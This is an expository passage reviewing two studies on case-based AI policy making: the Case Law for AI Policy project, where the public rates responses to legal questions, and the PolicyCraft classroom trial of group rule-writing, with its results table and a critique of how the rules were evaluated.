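In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the method behind the Case Law for AI Policy project. Experts identify the details that matter in a case, a language model varies those details to create new versions, and the public edits and judges the results. The researchers tried the method on legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from an online forum, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. In a case about a company that sells data about the players of its mobile game, the details included whether any players were children.

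Members of the public rate five types of response to each question: a warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a request for more information. They say how appropriate each one is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Asking about both harms is sensible because a person may trust herself with specific legal advice but worry about what others will do with it. A model could later use these judgments, along with written principles, to answer similar questions.

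The paper mainly explains the process and discusses how developers might use the results, so it offers little evidence about how a model would behave. Feng and colleagues also think that cases on which people have no firm view may make poor precedents. Leaving those cases out could limit the method's value, because the collection would then be least helpful on the questions that a list of principles is also least likely to settle.

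Two of the same researchers later worked on PolicyCraft, a website where a group writes rules and tests them on cases. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried it with students who were writing rules about AI use in their own courses. Anyone could propose a rule or add a case to an existing one. For each case, students recorded what the rule implied and voted separately on what should happen. If the two differed, the site suggested editing the rule.

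One rule, for example, let students use AI to brainstorm project ideas as long as the ideas ultimately came from the students. One participant added a case that the rule seemed to forbid but that she thought should be allowed. Most of the others agreed with her, so a student rewrote the rule. After further changes, the rule won majority support.

This resembles the search for reflective equilibrium, but it favors verdicts over principles. The site suggested changing the rule whenever it conflicted with the majority's verdict, and never suggested that the verdict might be wrong. Students could still argue about a case and change their minds, but if a class had wanted to excuse a popular student and kept to that verdict, the site would have prompted it to weaken its rule.

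Two classes, with 68 students in all, tested the system for three days. The researchers split each class at random into two groups and gave one group a version without the features for cases. At the end, each group voted on its own rules. The table counts a rule as well supported if votes in favour exceeded votes against by more than half the size of the group.

| Group | Rules proposed | Well-supported rules |
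|---|---|---|
| Class 1, with cases | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Class 1, without cases | 31 | 7 (23%) |
| Class 2, with cases | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Class 2, without cases | 19 | 7 (37%) |

In the second class, the two groups ended up with almost the same number of well-supported rules, so the main difference was that students who used cases proposed fewer unpopular rules. They also found it easier to understand why people disagreed. However, students in a group influence one another, and there were only two groups of each kind. Only the version with cases included AI assistants that helped students write and revise rules, so the assistants may explain some of the difference.

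People outside the classes saw no significant difference in quality between the two sets of rules. Some liked the clearer guidance in the rules based on cases, while others thought there was too much of it to remember. The instructors had similar reactions. They combined and shortened the rules before adopting them.

Kuo and colleagues judged the rules by how much support they received, not by how they worked when applied. They could have held back a few cases while the students wrote the rules, then compared the students' verdicts on those cases with those of an outsider using only the finished rules. If the outsider usually reached the same verdicts, the rules would have captured what the students wanted. Developers could test a constitution the same way, with a model in place of the outsider.
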